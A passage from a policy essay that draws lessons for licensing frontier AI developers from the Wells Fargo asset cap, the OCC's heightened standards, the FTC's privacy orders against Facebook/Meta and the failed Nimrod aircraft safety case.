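The Federal Reserve had used a much stronger measure against Wells Fargo four years before it examined SVB's governance. In February 2018, it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The order followed scandals that had harmed millions of customers, according to Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025). To have the limit lifted, Wells Fargo had to adopt and carry out plans for effective board oversight and better risk management, then have an independent party review the results. Wells Fargo (2025) describes "wide-ranging requirements to support board effectiveness" and company-wide improvements in managing compliance and operational risk. The bank also had to replace three directors, according to Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

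The order combined a management-based requirement with a test of the outcome. The bank planned its own repairs, but writing and following the plans was not enough to end the order.

The order against Wells Fargo ended in two stages. On 3 June 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap, after reviewing the bank's work and the outside assessments and making its own assessment of corporate governance and risk management across the firm. The rest of the order stayed in force until the Federal Reserve (2026) terminated it on 5 March 2026. By then the bank had completed two outside reviews and had demonstrated that the improvements made its risk programme effective. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that no public consent order against the bank remained.

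An AI regulator could lift restrictions in two stages, as happened with the bank. The bank was allowed to grow again once it had made the changes and an outsider had reviewed them, but it remained under the order for another nine months. A developer that had just rebuilt its risk governance could resume large training runs under temporary conditions while its supervisor watched how well the new arrangements worked over the next few releases.

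### What the proof cost

The cap lasted seven years and four months, and the whole order lasted about eight years. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, four months after the order began, so the cap was in place for nearly the whole history of GPT models up to 2025. An AI supervisor could not wait that long to find out whether a company's governance was effective.

Verification accounts for only part of the time. The Federal Reserve wrote that the repair work "spanned nearly a decade", and neither of its announcements separates the years Wells Fargo spent fixing its governance from the time reviewers spent checking it. Wells Fargo was also the country's fourth-largest lender, with far more staff and branches than any AI developer. A frontier AI company with a few thousand employees should be quicker to repair and inspect. But its supervisor would still have to wait for real decisions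 to examine, and important ones may come only a few times a year.

The order also required a good deal of work from the Federal Reserve, which did not rely on the outside reviewers alone. The bank therefore could not have ended the cap by hiring a firm that approved everything. But neither announcement explains how anyone measured effectiveness, so outsiders cannot tell whether the standard was demanding or apply it to another company.

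The cap made the requirement credible because it became more expensive each year. Suppose that a bank has assets A, earns a yearly profit of r on each dollar of assets, and would have grown at a rate g without the cap. The profit it loses in year t is:

r × A × ((1 + g)^t − 1)

For a hypothetical bank with $1 trillion in assets and a 1% return on them, which would otherwise grow 5% a year, the cap costs $0.5 billion in the first year and about $4.1 billion in the seventh, for a total of about $15.5 billion over seven years. A real bank could reduce the loss by moving into business that needs few assets. But each month of delay under a cap still costs more than the last, while a fine is the same however long the company takes to fix the problem.

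The cap also shifted the burden of proof from supervisors to the bank. SVB carried on while its supervisors gathered the evidence of bad governance they felt they needed to justify a downgrade, whereas Wells Fargo could not grow until it had shown that its governance was good enough. *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (regreport.info, 2025) quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, crediting "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision". He did not mention the cap, but it gave the managers a strong reason to focus.

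The comparison is a little unfair to SVB's supervisors. Wells Fargo's scandals were public before the order, so the Federal Reserve could point to harm already done, whereas SVB was popular and profitable. A growth cap would have made sense for SVB in 2020, when the bank was outgrowing its controls. One of its directors later told supervisors that controls always lag growth. By the time supervisors formally criticised the board in May 2022, customers were already withdrawing money and a cap would have achieved little.

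For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the asset cap would be a limit on the computing power it may use for a training run, or a ban on releasing anything more capable than its current models. Either would probably hurt the developer sooner than the cap hurt Wells Fargo, because a developer can fall behind its competitors in months. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may also be tempted to lift the restriction before anyone has shown that the repairs work, so the licence should state in advance what evidence is required to lift it.

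### The heightened standards for national banks

A different agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. After the 2008 crisis it began telling large banks informally what it expected of their governance, and in 2014 it turned these "heightened expectations" into written guidelines (OCC, 2025). The guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They never covered SVB because it had a state charter.

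The guidelines prescribe the most detailed structure of any case so far. Each bank should have a written framework that divides risk work among the three lines of defence. The guidelines specify when risk managers should take a problem to the chief executive or the board, whom a unit should inform when it exceeds a risk limit, and what an internal audit report should contain. At least two directors must be independent. The board should challenge management, receive regular training, assess itself every year and approve documents ranging from the statement of acceptable risk to the talent management programme.

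On 30 December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion. The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, and the number of banking groups from 31 to five. The OCC could still apply the guidelines to a smaller bank whose operations were highly complex or unusually risky, but has said it would do so only in extraordinary circumstances. The comment period closed on 2 March 2026, and the OCC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

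The OCC argues that the change would let banks below the new threshold fit roles to their own business and try new ways of managing risk. It also says directors would have more time for strategy and the most important risks, and examiners could concentrate on the largest banks. The smaller banks would still have to operate safely and maintain "robust risk governance frameworks", so they would move from a prescribed structure to something close to an outcome-based requirement.

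These arguments are reasonable, but they also count against keeping the guidelines for the biggest banks. If approving a talent programme distracts directors from serious risks, it does so at a bank with $3 trillion in assets too, where the distraction could do more harm. The OCC answers that only the danger posed by the largest banks can justify the burden. It may not be fully convinced, because it also asked for views on whether to rescind the guidelines altogether. By the OCC's reasoning, frontier AI developers would resemble the eight remaining banks more than the 30 it would release, because they are few and their failures could harm many people outside the company.

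### From process to material financial risk

The proposal is part of a wider change in American bank supervision. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, finalised a rule that directs examiners towards material financial risks and limits how far they look back, according to Sanneh (2026) in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the rule sets a higher threshold for formal criticism of a bank and leaves banks with more of the responsibility for smaller risks. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies presented the new standards as a move away from concerns about process and documentation.

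The Federal Reserve has shifted in the same direction and revised how it rates large banks. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. Because the rating method changed, the rise is weak evidence that the banks are better run.

Supporters of the shift often point to SVB. Jeremy Newell told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble management consulting, and that examiners should focus on the core financial risks that brought the bank down. Much in the record supports him. Supervisors discussed a full examination of SVB's interest-rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first, and the bank failed before it took place. In earlier years a single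 examiner had covered interest-rate risk, sometimes along with other subjects, in two or three weeks. Of the 31 open findings, one dealt with the bank's interest-rate model, and supervisors issued it in November 2022. The Federal Reserve OIG found that supervisors of large banks tended to focus on risk management and its processes, and recommended a better balance with financial indicators.

But SVB also shows why a supervisor should not wait for financial damage. Examiners had noticed weak risk management by 2018, when the bank was profitable and interest rates had not yet caused it serious losses. They had about four years to act, and the bank's good financial results were one of their main reasons for not acting. By the time the losses were large, the bank had few good options left.

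The OCC's version of the new approach would focus examiners on practices that are likely to do material harm to a bank's finances, even if no loss has occurred. An examiner could have argued in 2021 that SVB's practices met that description, but proving it would have been difficult. The Federal Reserve found that pressure for more evidence had contributed to delays and had sometimes led staff to take no action. A rule that sets a higher standard for criticism could have the same effect on examiners who see poor governance at a profitable bank.

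The dispute is partly about labels, because the same problem can be both a measurable financial risk and a failure of governance. SVB's was both. The bank had exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk for years and had done little except adjust the model. Examiners saw the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2020 one examiner proposed an advisory, which is weaker than a formal finding, telling the bank that it was not reporting the breaches upwards or correcting them.

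An AI supervisor would need this kind of evidence more than a bank examiner does, because the examiner can also rely on the assets, losses and deposits that banks report every quarter. Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test their models against them. A supervisor could ask for every case in the past year in which a model exceeded a threshold, then check who was told and whether the company changed the model, its safeguards or the test.

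## Facebook's privacy committee: a structure written by a regulator

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has been under privacy orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, since 2012. The first order let the company design its own privacy programme. After that programme failed, the FTC negotiated a second order that specifies committees, officers, reports and meetings.

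### Why the first order failed

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. The settlement, which became final in 2012, banned further deception and required a comprehensive privacy programme covering new and existing products. An independent professional had to audit the programme every two years for 20 years. The FTC (2012) explained in a letter to a member of the public who wanted an immediate fine that it could seek civil penalties only if Facebook broke the order. The order was management-based regulation, because Facebook had to run a programme but could decide most of its content.

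Facebook (2013) told the FTC that its assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found in the first audit that the programme was "operating effectively" between August 2012 and February 2013. But *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) describes how Facebook, within months of the order, made it harder for users to find out how to stop sharing data with outside apps. Serious violations continued while PricewaterhouseCoopers was reviewing the company.

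In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC investigated and alleged that apps could collect information about a user's friends even when those friends had restricted who could see it. It also alleged that Facebook enforced its rules on app developers unevenly, depending on how much each developer spent on advertising. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

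In a joint statement explaining why they added so much detail to the new settlement, *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, the commissioners who approved it argue that information about privacy should reach several people inside and outside the company, so that if one misses a problem another can catch it (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019). Under the new terms, assessors may no longer rely mainly on what managers say and must explain why their evidence is good enough, which suggests the FTC thought the earlier audits had fallen short on both points.

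### What the second order prescribes

Facebook agreed to the terms and a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, in July 2019. The terms took effect in April 2020 and last at least 20 years. The table summarises the main terms of the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

| Part | What the order fixes | Who checks it |
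|---|---|---|
| Privacy committee of the board | Independent directors who understand privacy policies and compliance; at least four meetings a year; quarterly briefings from managers, and quarterly meetings with the assessor, partly without managers | A nominating committee of independent directors decides who qualifies |
| Compliance officers | One or more employees to run the privacy programme, including the Chief Privacy Officer for Product | The privacy committee approves them, and only a majority of it can remove them |
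| Certifications | The chief executive and the compliance officers certify the programme every quarter and compliance with the whole order every year | The FTC |
| Product reviews | A privacy review before every new or modified product, service or practice; a written report if the risk is material, including safeguards the company rejected and why | The assessor receives the reports every quarter, and the FTC can request them |
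| Independent assessor | A report on the programme's first six months, then one every two years, listing any gaps | The privacy committee judges the assessor's independence; the FTC approves the company's choice |

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled nearly 60% of shareholders' votes in 2019, so the order required Facebook to change its charter. Removing a committee member for good-faith work on privacy now takes two-thirds of the votes, more than Zuckerberg had. This protects directors only during their terms. Chopra objects that Zuckerberg's votes also determine who sits on the nominating committee, which recommends members of the privacy committee.

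The chief executive's certification is weaker than it looks, because Zuckerberg is allowed to base it solely on personal knowledge, certifications from staff, and summaries of the product reviews and serious incidents. False certifications can bring civil and criminal penalties, but he could sign honestly if his staff had hidden a problem from him. The British duty on senior managers to take reasonable steps is stricter.

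The FTC can check most of this easily. It can demand documents within 14 days, take sworn testimony, interview employees who agree to talk, and have its staff pose as ordinary users. Posing as users is the most useful for checking outcomes, since it can reveal what the company does with people's data even if the paperwork is perfect.

### Five channels with a common source

Simons and colleagues count five overlapping channels of compliance: the privacy committee, the chief executive, the compliance officers, the assessor and the FTC. If each channel independently has a probability q of missing a given problem, the chance that all five miss it is q^5, or about 3% when q is one half.

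In practice, all five receive much of their information from the product reviews. Let c be the probability that a product team leaves a risk out of its review, and suppose that nobody else can then see it. The chance that everyone misses the problem becomes:

c + (1 − c) × q^5

If c is 30%, the result is about 32%, ten times the earlier figure. Adding another committee would barely change that result, but halving c would cut it to about 18%. The formula is too pessimistic about Facebook, because the assessor must do some independent testing and FTC staff can try the products themselves. But it shows why a regulator that prescribes several layers of oversight should focus most on the report they all rely on.

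### The dissents and the majority's reply

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, blamed the violations on Facebook's advertising business, which earns more when the company knows more about its users. The order did not change that incentive and, in his view, let Facebook decide how much data to collect as long as it documented the decision. He compared this to letting carmakers write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of requiring seatbelts.

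Chopra's main example was Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. Under the order, the company would have to describe the risks to users, any way of obtaining their consent, and the safeguards it had decided against, but it could then go ahead. The privacy committee had no specific authority over the privacy programme's design or budget, and could not stop the integration. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release.

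Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, doubted that the terms would have "a meaningful disciplining effect" (quoted in NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court*, 2019) and wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine* reports that Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty leaked. Investors may have feared something worse, but they evidently did not expect the order to damage the business.

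Simons and colleagues reply that the FTC enforces the law and cannot regulate "by fiat". It can obtain only what it wins in court or negotiates, and a trial would have taken years. A judge would probably not have ordered any change to Facebook's board, because the FTC could not prove that the existing board was illegal. Limits on how much data companies may collect were for Congress to set.

This is a good defence of settling in 2019. It is less convincing on the committee's power, since no clause allows the committee to reject a product. The defence also makes the order a poor model for a licence. The FTC prescribed a structure partly because it could not limit conduct, whereas a law that created a licence could prescribe a structure and limit conduct.

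### What the new assessor found

Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor, with the government's approval. The first report covered October 2020 to April 2021 and ran to 230 pages, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Protiviti praised the company's investment and called the programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive", as quoted in MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. But Protiviti also concluded that the programme needed "substantial additional work".

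Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the settlement had "already improved virtually every aspect" of how the company protected privacy. Two years later, the FTC drew a much harsher conclusion from the same assessment. It wrote in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* that the worst deficiencies and the sheer number of gaps posed "substantial risks to the public".

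Outsiders cannot tell who was right because the FTC's public version does not reveal what the gaps were, as Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) notes. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* has about a thousand numbered paragraphs on the programme's shortcomings, almost all blacked out. One surviving fragment quotes a witness on how hard it is to know "for sure that this data was never used in this feature". If Facebook could not trace its data reliably, its product reviews could be wrong even when all the paperwork was complete.

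The contrast with the first order's audit is still encouraging. In 2013 the assessor reported an effective programme while the company was misleading users, and in 2021 a different assessor, Protiviti, reported many gaps. The stricter terms may partly explain this, since they required the assessor to look for gaps and show the evidence. But the programme was also only six months old, and any competent reviewer would expect to find gaps in one that new.

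### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to run an effective privacy programme and of misleading users about two products. In the public text, the FTC does not accuse the company of failing to set up the privacy committee or appoint compliance officers. The main charge relied on the requirement that the programme be effective. Chopra had criticised this requirement for lacking any benchmark, but although it was vague, it allowed the FTC to bring a case that it could not have based on the committee's attendance records.

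The two product failures say little about whether the prescribed structure worked, because they mostly happened before it existed:

- **Messenger Kids:** coding errors let children talk to people their parents had not approved. The company fixed the last of these errors in July 2019, nine months before the second order took effect.
- **Expired apps:** in April 2018 Facebook promised to cut off an app's access to new private data if the user had not opened the app for 90 days. Some apps continued to receive data until June 2020.

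The warning about the second failure is also unusually well documented. An engineer discovered the error on 16 June 2020, and the company notified the FTC 13 days later, on 29 June. A supervisor that measured only how fast warnings travelled would have rated Facebook well, even though the error had existed for more than two years before anyone noticed it.

The American Action Forum, a policy institute, objects that the FTC relied on an assessment from 2021 when a newer one was due within months. This is a fair criticism of the evidence. It also shows a weakness in the timetable, because a report every two years is too infrequent for a company that constantly changes its products.

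The FTC's proposal went beyond governance. It would bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, even after they became adults. Meta also would not be allowed to release any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied fully and had no material gaps.

The ban on profiting from minors' data is the kind of direct limit on the business that Chopra had wanted. The pause resembles the growth cap on Wells Fargo, but the Federal Reserve made its own assessment before lifting that cap, while the FTC would leave the confirmation to a firm that Meta selects. A law firm's article, *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), warned that this assessor would become "the master of all new launches". An assessor in that position would face enormous pressure from its client to be lenient. Read literally, the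 pause would also block product changes that improved privacy.

Meta called the proposal a "political stunt", according to JD Supra (2023), and later told The Record that the allegations had no merit and that it had spent more than $5.5 billion on privacy since 2019. In its formal answer, Meta (2024) said it had disclosed the errors itself. Meta originally had 30 days to answer, but the filings listed in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) show repeated extensions, and it responded after eleven months.

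Most of the dispute since then has concerned who may change the order:

- **November 2023:** Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, ruled that he had no jurisdiction to stop the FTC, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*.
- **March 2024:** another judge refused to halt the proceeding in a separate case that Meta had brought, as Fortune (2024) reported.
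- **January 2025:** the commissioners decided that they had the authority to modify the order without Meta's consent.
- **May 2025:** an appeals court revived Meta's challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025), and sent it back to Kelly.
- **April 2026:** the government opposed Meta's new request for an injunction, as reported in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026).

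Meta and the FTC were still arguing in mid-November 2026. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told the judge that only the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement. The FTC's proposal is now more than three and a half years old. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time, so a licence should state who can amend its conditions, how quickly, and whether amendments apply during an appeal.

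New Mexico obtained a penalty five times the FTC's without regulating Meta's governance. In September 2026 a jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy and other matters (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). A judge then ordered it to pay $25 billion (Law360, *BREAKING: Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). An award that large may deter future lies, but it came years after Cambridge Analytica.

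### A new name, new products and AI

Since 2020 the company has changed its name, expanded into virtual reality and made generative AI central to its plans. The order's broadest terms have worked well through these changes. The order binds successors and subsidiaries, so Meta simply notified the FTC of its new name in October 2021. The duty to review every "new or modified product, service, or practice" covers an AI assistant without amendment.

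Terms that refer to particular features or positions are more easily outdated. One facial recognition protection covers users who had a setting called "Tag Suggestions", and in 2023 the FTC proposed extending the protections to other future uses. The order also requires the Chief Privacy Officer for Product to be a compliance officer but has no provision for what happens if Meta abolishes the position. Its terms for the chief executive are better, because they name Zuckerberg and define who takes over the duties if he leaves.

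The 2023 proposal also shows the value of broad wording. It would stop Meta from using minors' data to enrich its "data models and algorithms", and by April 2026 *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) was describing a possible ban on using that data to train AI.

NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to use AI to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues.

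The order does not require a person to conduct the reviews, so automating them is not a breach in itself. Software could check every small change consistently, which would help the reviews keep pace. But if the software relies on a questionnaire, the team that wants to launch the product controls the information the software receives, and a risk that the team overlooks may never reach the assessor or the privacy committee.

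The assessor must evaluate any safeguard that the company changes during an assessment period. The first period ended in April 2021 and each later one lasts two years, so the full assessment of a change made in the summer of 2025 would not be due until mid-2027. A supervisor could check such a change sooner by having experts repeat a random sample of the automated reviews.

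## The Nimrod safety case: how a demonstration of safety became paperwork

In Meta's product reviews, the people who want approval also write the document that everyone else relies on. Safety cases can have the same weakness, although they are more demanding because somebody else has to accept the argument. OpenAI began to introduce safety cases in 2026, but Britain has required them in several industries for decades. One of the best-documented British failures involved the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft.

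### Why Lord Cullen wanted operators to make the argument

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. They became much more prominent after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, spent 13 months on an inquiry into the disaster and made 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990).

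The Independent summarised Cullen's criticisms of the regulator, the Department of Energy. The department had kept to narrowly prescriptive regulations under a 1971 act, and Cullen thought this had held back offshore safety by "many years". British law on workplace safety had already moved towards setting goals, and Parliament had extended that law offshore in 1977. The department's inspections were also poor. Critics had long objected that the same department was responsible both for safety and for getting oil and gas out of the sea quickly.

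Poor inspections and a conflict of interest would weaken a regulator under any kind of rule, so Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against prescription than it may seem. Cullen recommended changing the rules so that each installation would need a safety case that the regulator accepted before operations began, backed by goal-setting regulations (Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*).

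The resulting regulations took effect in 1993. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that an operator had to demonstrate that it had adequate systems for managing safety and that its measures would reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". After November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case, which made acceptance close to an outcome-based licence.

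### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

His executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Each change contributed to the danger. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the pipes were at 400 degrees and the bay had no fire suppression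 system.

A safety case should have caught this combination. Military regulations of September 2002 required one for each type of aircraft, to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Even allowing for hindsight, this conclusion is unusually well supported, because the people writing the case had already listed the fire hazard, as H73, and only had to assess it properly.

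### Who wrote, advised on and accepted the case

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005.

| Organisation | Role | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Wrote the first two phases | It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this to its customer. |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | It never clarified its role, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. |
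| Nimrod Integrated Project Team, part of the Ministry of Defence | Customer; accepted BAE's work and carried out the third phase | It put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and rated H73 "Tolerable". |

Somewhere between 40% and just under 70% of the hazards had unfinished entries, a range that allows for overlap between the open and unclassified groups, since H73 was in both. For many of the unfinished entries, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it still gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave said in his speech that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

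The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself. It rated the fire risk as tolerable on a basis Haddon-Cave considered "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the safety case, and few knew it existed. The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

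### How the demonstration became a formality

Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record proved much less than they thought. By the same calculation as for AI developers with clean records, 30 years without such a fire would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with this annual chance of losing an aircraft to one:

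p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so by 2004 the relevant record was about 15 years long. That puts the limit at about 18%.

Haddon-Cave found that people throughout military aviation already believed their aircraft were safe, so they treated the safety case as a document to produce. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the aircraft wrote long, repetitive reports, partly to justify their invoices and partly for what he called the "thud factor". The reports gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He cites Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, who considers it the biggest trap to believe that the goal is to produce a document. BAE could deliver its Nimrod reports and close the task while hazard H73 was still open.

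The reviewers, QinetiQ and the project team, accepted BAE's account of its own work, so involving three organisations provided little more protection than involving one. The project team was also a poor choice to accept the case because it had to keep the fleet flying and cut costs. The Department of Energy had a similar conflict when it was responsible for both oil production and safety.

Cullen had heard similar complaints in a later inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Another witness said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". These problems were therefore known from 2001, the year work on the Nimrod case began.

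Box-ticking takes a different form under a prescribed structure. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee heard about broken limits, but the bank did little about them. An inspector can expose this kind of box-ticking by checking whether the committee changed any decisions. To expose it in a safety case, the inspector has to test the argument, for instance by choosing one hazard and tracing it from the document to the aircraft.

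Some of that testing is easy. Anyone who opened BAE's reports could have counted the open hazards without knowing anything about fuel systems. But seeing that "Tolerable" was the wrong rating for H73 took engineering knowledge, and a supervisor without it would probably have accepted the rating. A bad safety case can also do more harm than a powerless committee, because it gives people a specific reason to believe the system is safe. Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" for this reason.

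### Cuts and reorganisation

The project team worked in an organisation that was constantly changing. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, traces the upheaval to a 1998 defence review. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported aircraft in service, had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while repeatedly restructuring. Meanwhile, operations in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the fleet.

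The Ministry removed several safeguards. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and cut a senior tier from the chain through which it delegated responsibility for airworthiness. The project team's leader said he felt "abandoned" after that tier disappeared. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained, but did not excuse, the leader's failures.

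A team had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety. Notes of a meeting that September described the team's report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

This history complicates any choice between prescribed structures and outcome-based requirements. The duty to demonstrate safety took effect in 2002, while the Ministry was dismantling the posts and audits that might have ensured an honest demonstration. An AI developer that reorganises its safety teams while writing a safety case would run the same risk. A supervisor could require it to report any change in who writes, challenges or accepts the case.

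### Remedies that prescribe posts and reporting lines

Haddon-Cave responded to the failure of a safety case with many structural rules. The table compares some of his recommendations with the response described in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. The Ministry created the MAA (Military Aviation Authority) to regulate air safety.

| Recommendation | What it prescribes | Response |
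|---|---|---|
| A single regulator under a full-time three-star officer | A body, and the rank of its head | The MAA opened in April 2010. |
| Duty holders at three levels, up to the top of each service | Who is responsible for risk to life | The Ministry accepted this and appointed them. |
| A chief engineer in each service | A post | The services made the appointments. |
| A direct line from airworthiness engineers to the regulator, bypassing the chain of command | A reporting line | Auditors found that engineers could use it. |
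| A project engineer who is not also the team leader, where possible | A separation of roles | At least one team still combined the two. |
| In-house safety cases, with a major role for front-line staff | Who writes the case | Manufacturers still supply the initial design case; front-line involvement was growing. |
| Safety cases owned by the regulator | Who owns the case | The Ministry gave them to duty holders, and the MAA audits them. |

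The direct line to the regulator is especially relevant to AI companies because it lets an engineer whose manager ignores a warning take it to someone outside the chain of command. Employees can do the same with the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The duty holders resemble the named senior managers at British banks.

The Ministry was probably right to change the recommendation on ownership, because a regulator that owned each safety case would have to judge its own work. Bringing the writing in-house solves only part of the problem, because the Ministry's own team gave H73 the rating that proved fatal.

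Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, proportionate, easy to understand and renamed "Risk Cases". The military definition had required a case "that a system is safe", which encourages the writer to start from the conclusion. He proposed requiring "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to a level as low as reasonably practicable. The Ministry adopted the new definition for aviation but rejected the new name as confusing.

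The panel's comments also show that it is much easier to verify that posts have been filled than that results have been achieved. The panel marked the appointment of chief engineers as completed, but described safety culture as "work in progress" and did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become slimmer. The regulator had never been fully staffed. By 2014 a later panel was satisfied that the Ministry had implemented the recommendations as intended, according to MAA External Audit Panel (2017).

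The prescribed posts still exist. Issue 13 of *RA1020*, the military's regulation on duty holders, tells them to appoint a senior operator, a chief air engineer and managers for airworthiness and maintenance. Safety cases are also still used. The MAA's *MASSC*, a manual on how to write them, has a chapter on pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its example, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors an appendix on the same failures.

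### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Her main objection is confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and may overlook evidence that it isn't. In a mailing-list discussion, Rae summarised a further step in Leveson's argument, that the regulator comes to share the mindset of those presenting the evidence when it should be acting as their adversary (Rae and Ladkin, 2014, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*).

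MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe. The Nimrod fits this description well, but Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases. He thought they were open to abuse but "invaluable" if people used them properly.

Ladkin replied to Rae by asking why people who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias, if it is such a problem. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, draws on experience of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to both civil aviation authorities and safety-case regulators. It reports no systematic difference in how assessors approached the two.

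These replies show that bias may affect every kind of approval, but they rest on personal experience and omit a difference between the systems. An applicant cannot skip a test that the regulator has fixed, but in a safety case the applicant selects much of the evidence, so a biased applicant can more easily avoid the tests it might fail.

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at York, reject the criticism that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, since good practice is to write the case alongside the design. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

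If so, better instructions to the writer will not be enough. Kelly notes that a safety case needs one person able to build it and another able to challenge it, and that the challenger is too often missing. A licence could require the developer to appoint someone to argue that the model is unsafe, and to send that argument to the supervisor with the safety case. This would prescribe a role to make an outcome-based requirement work.

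### Whether safety-case regimes reduce accidents

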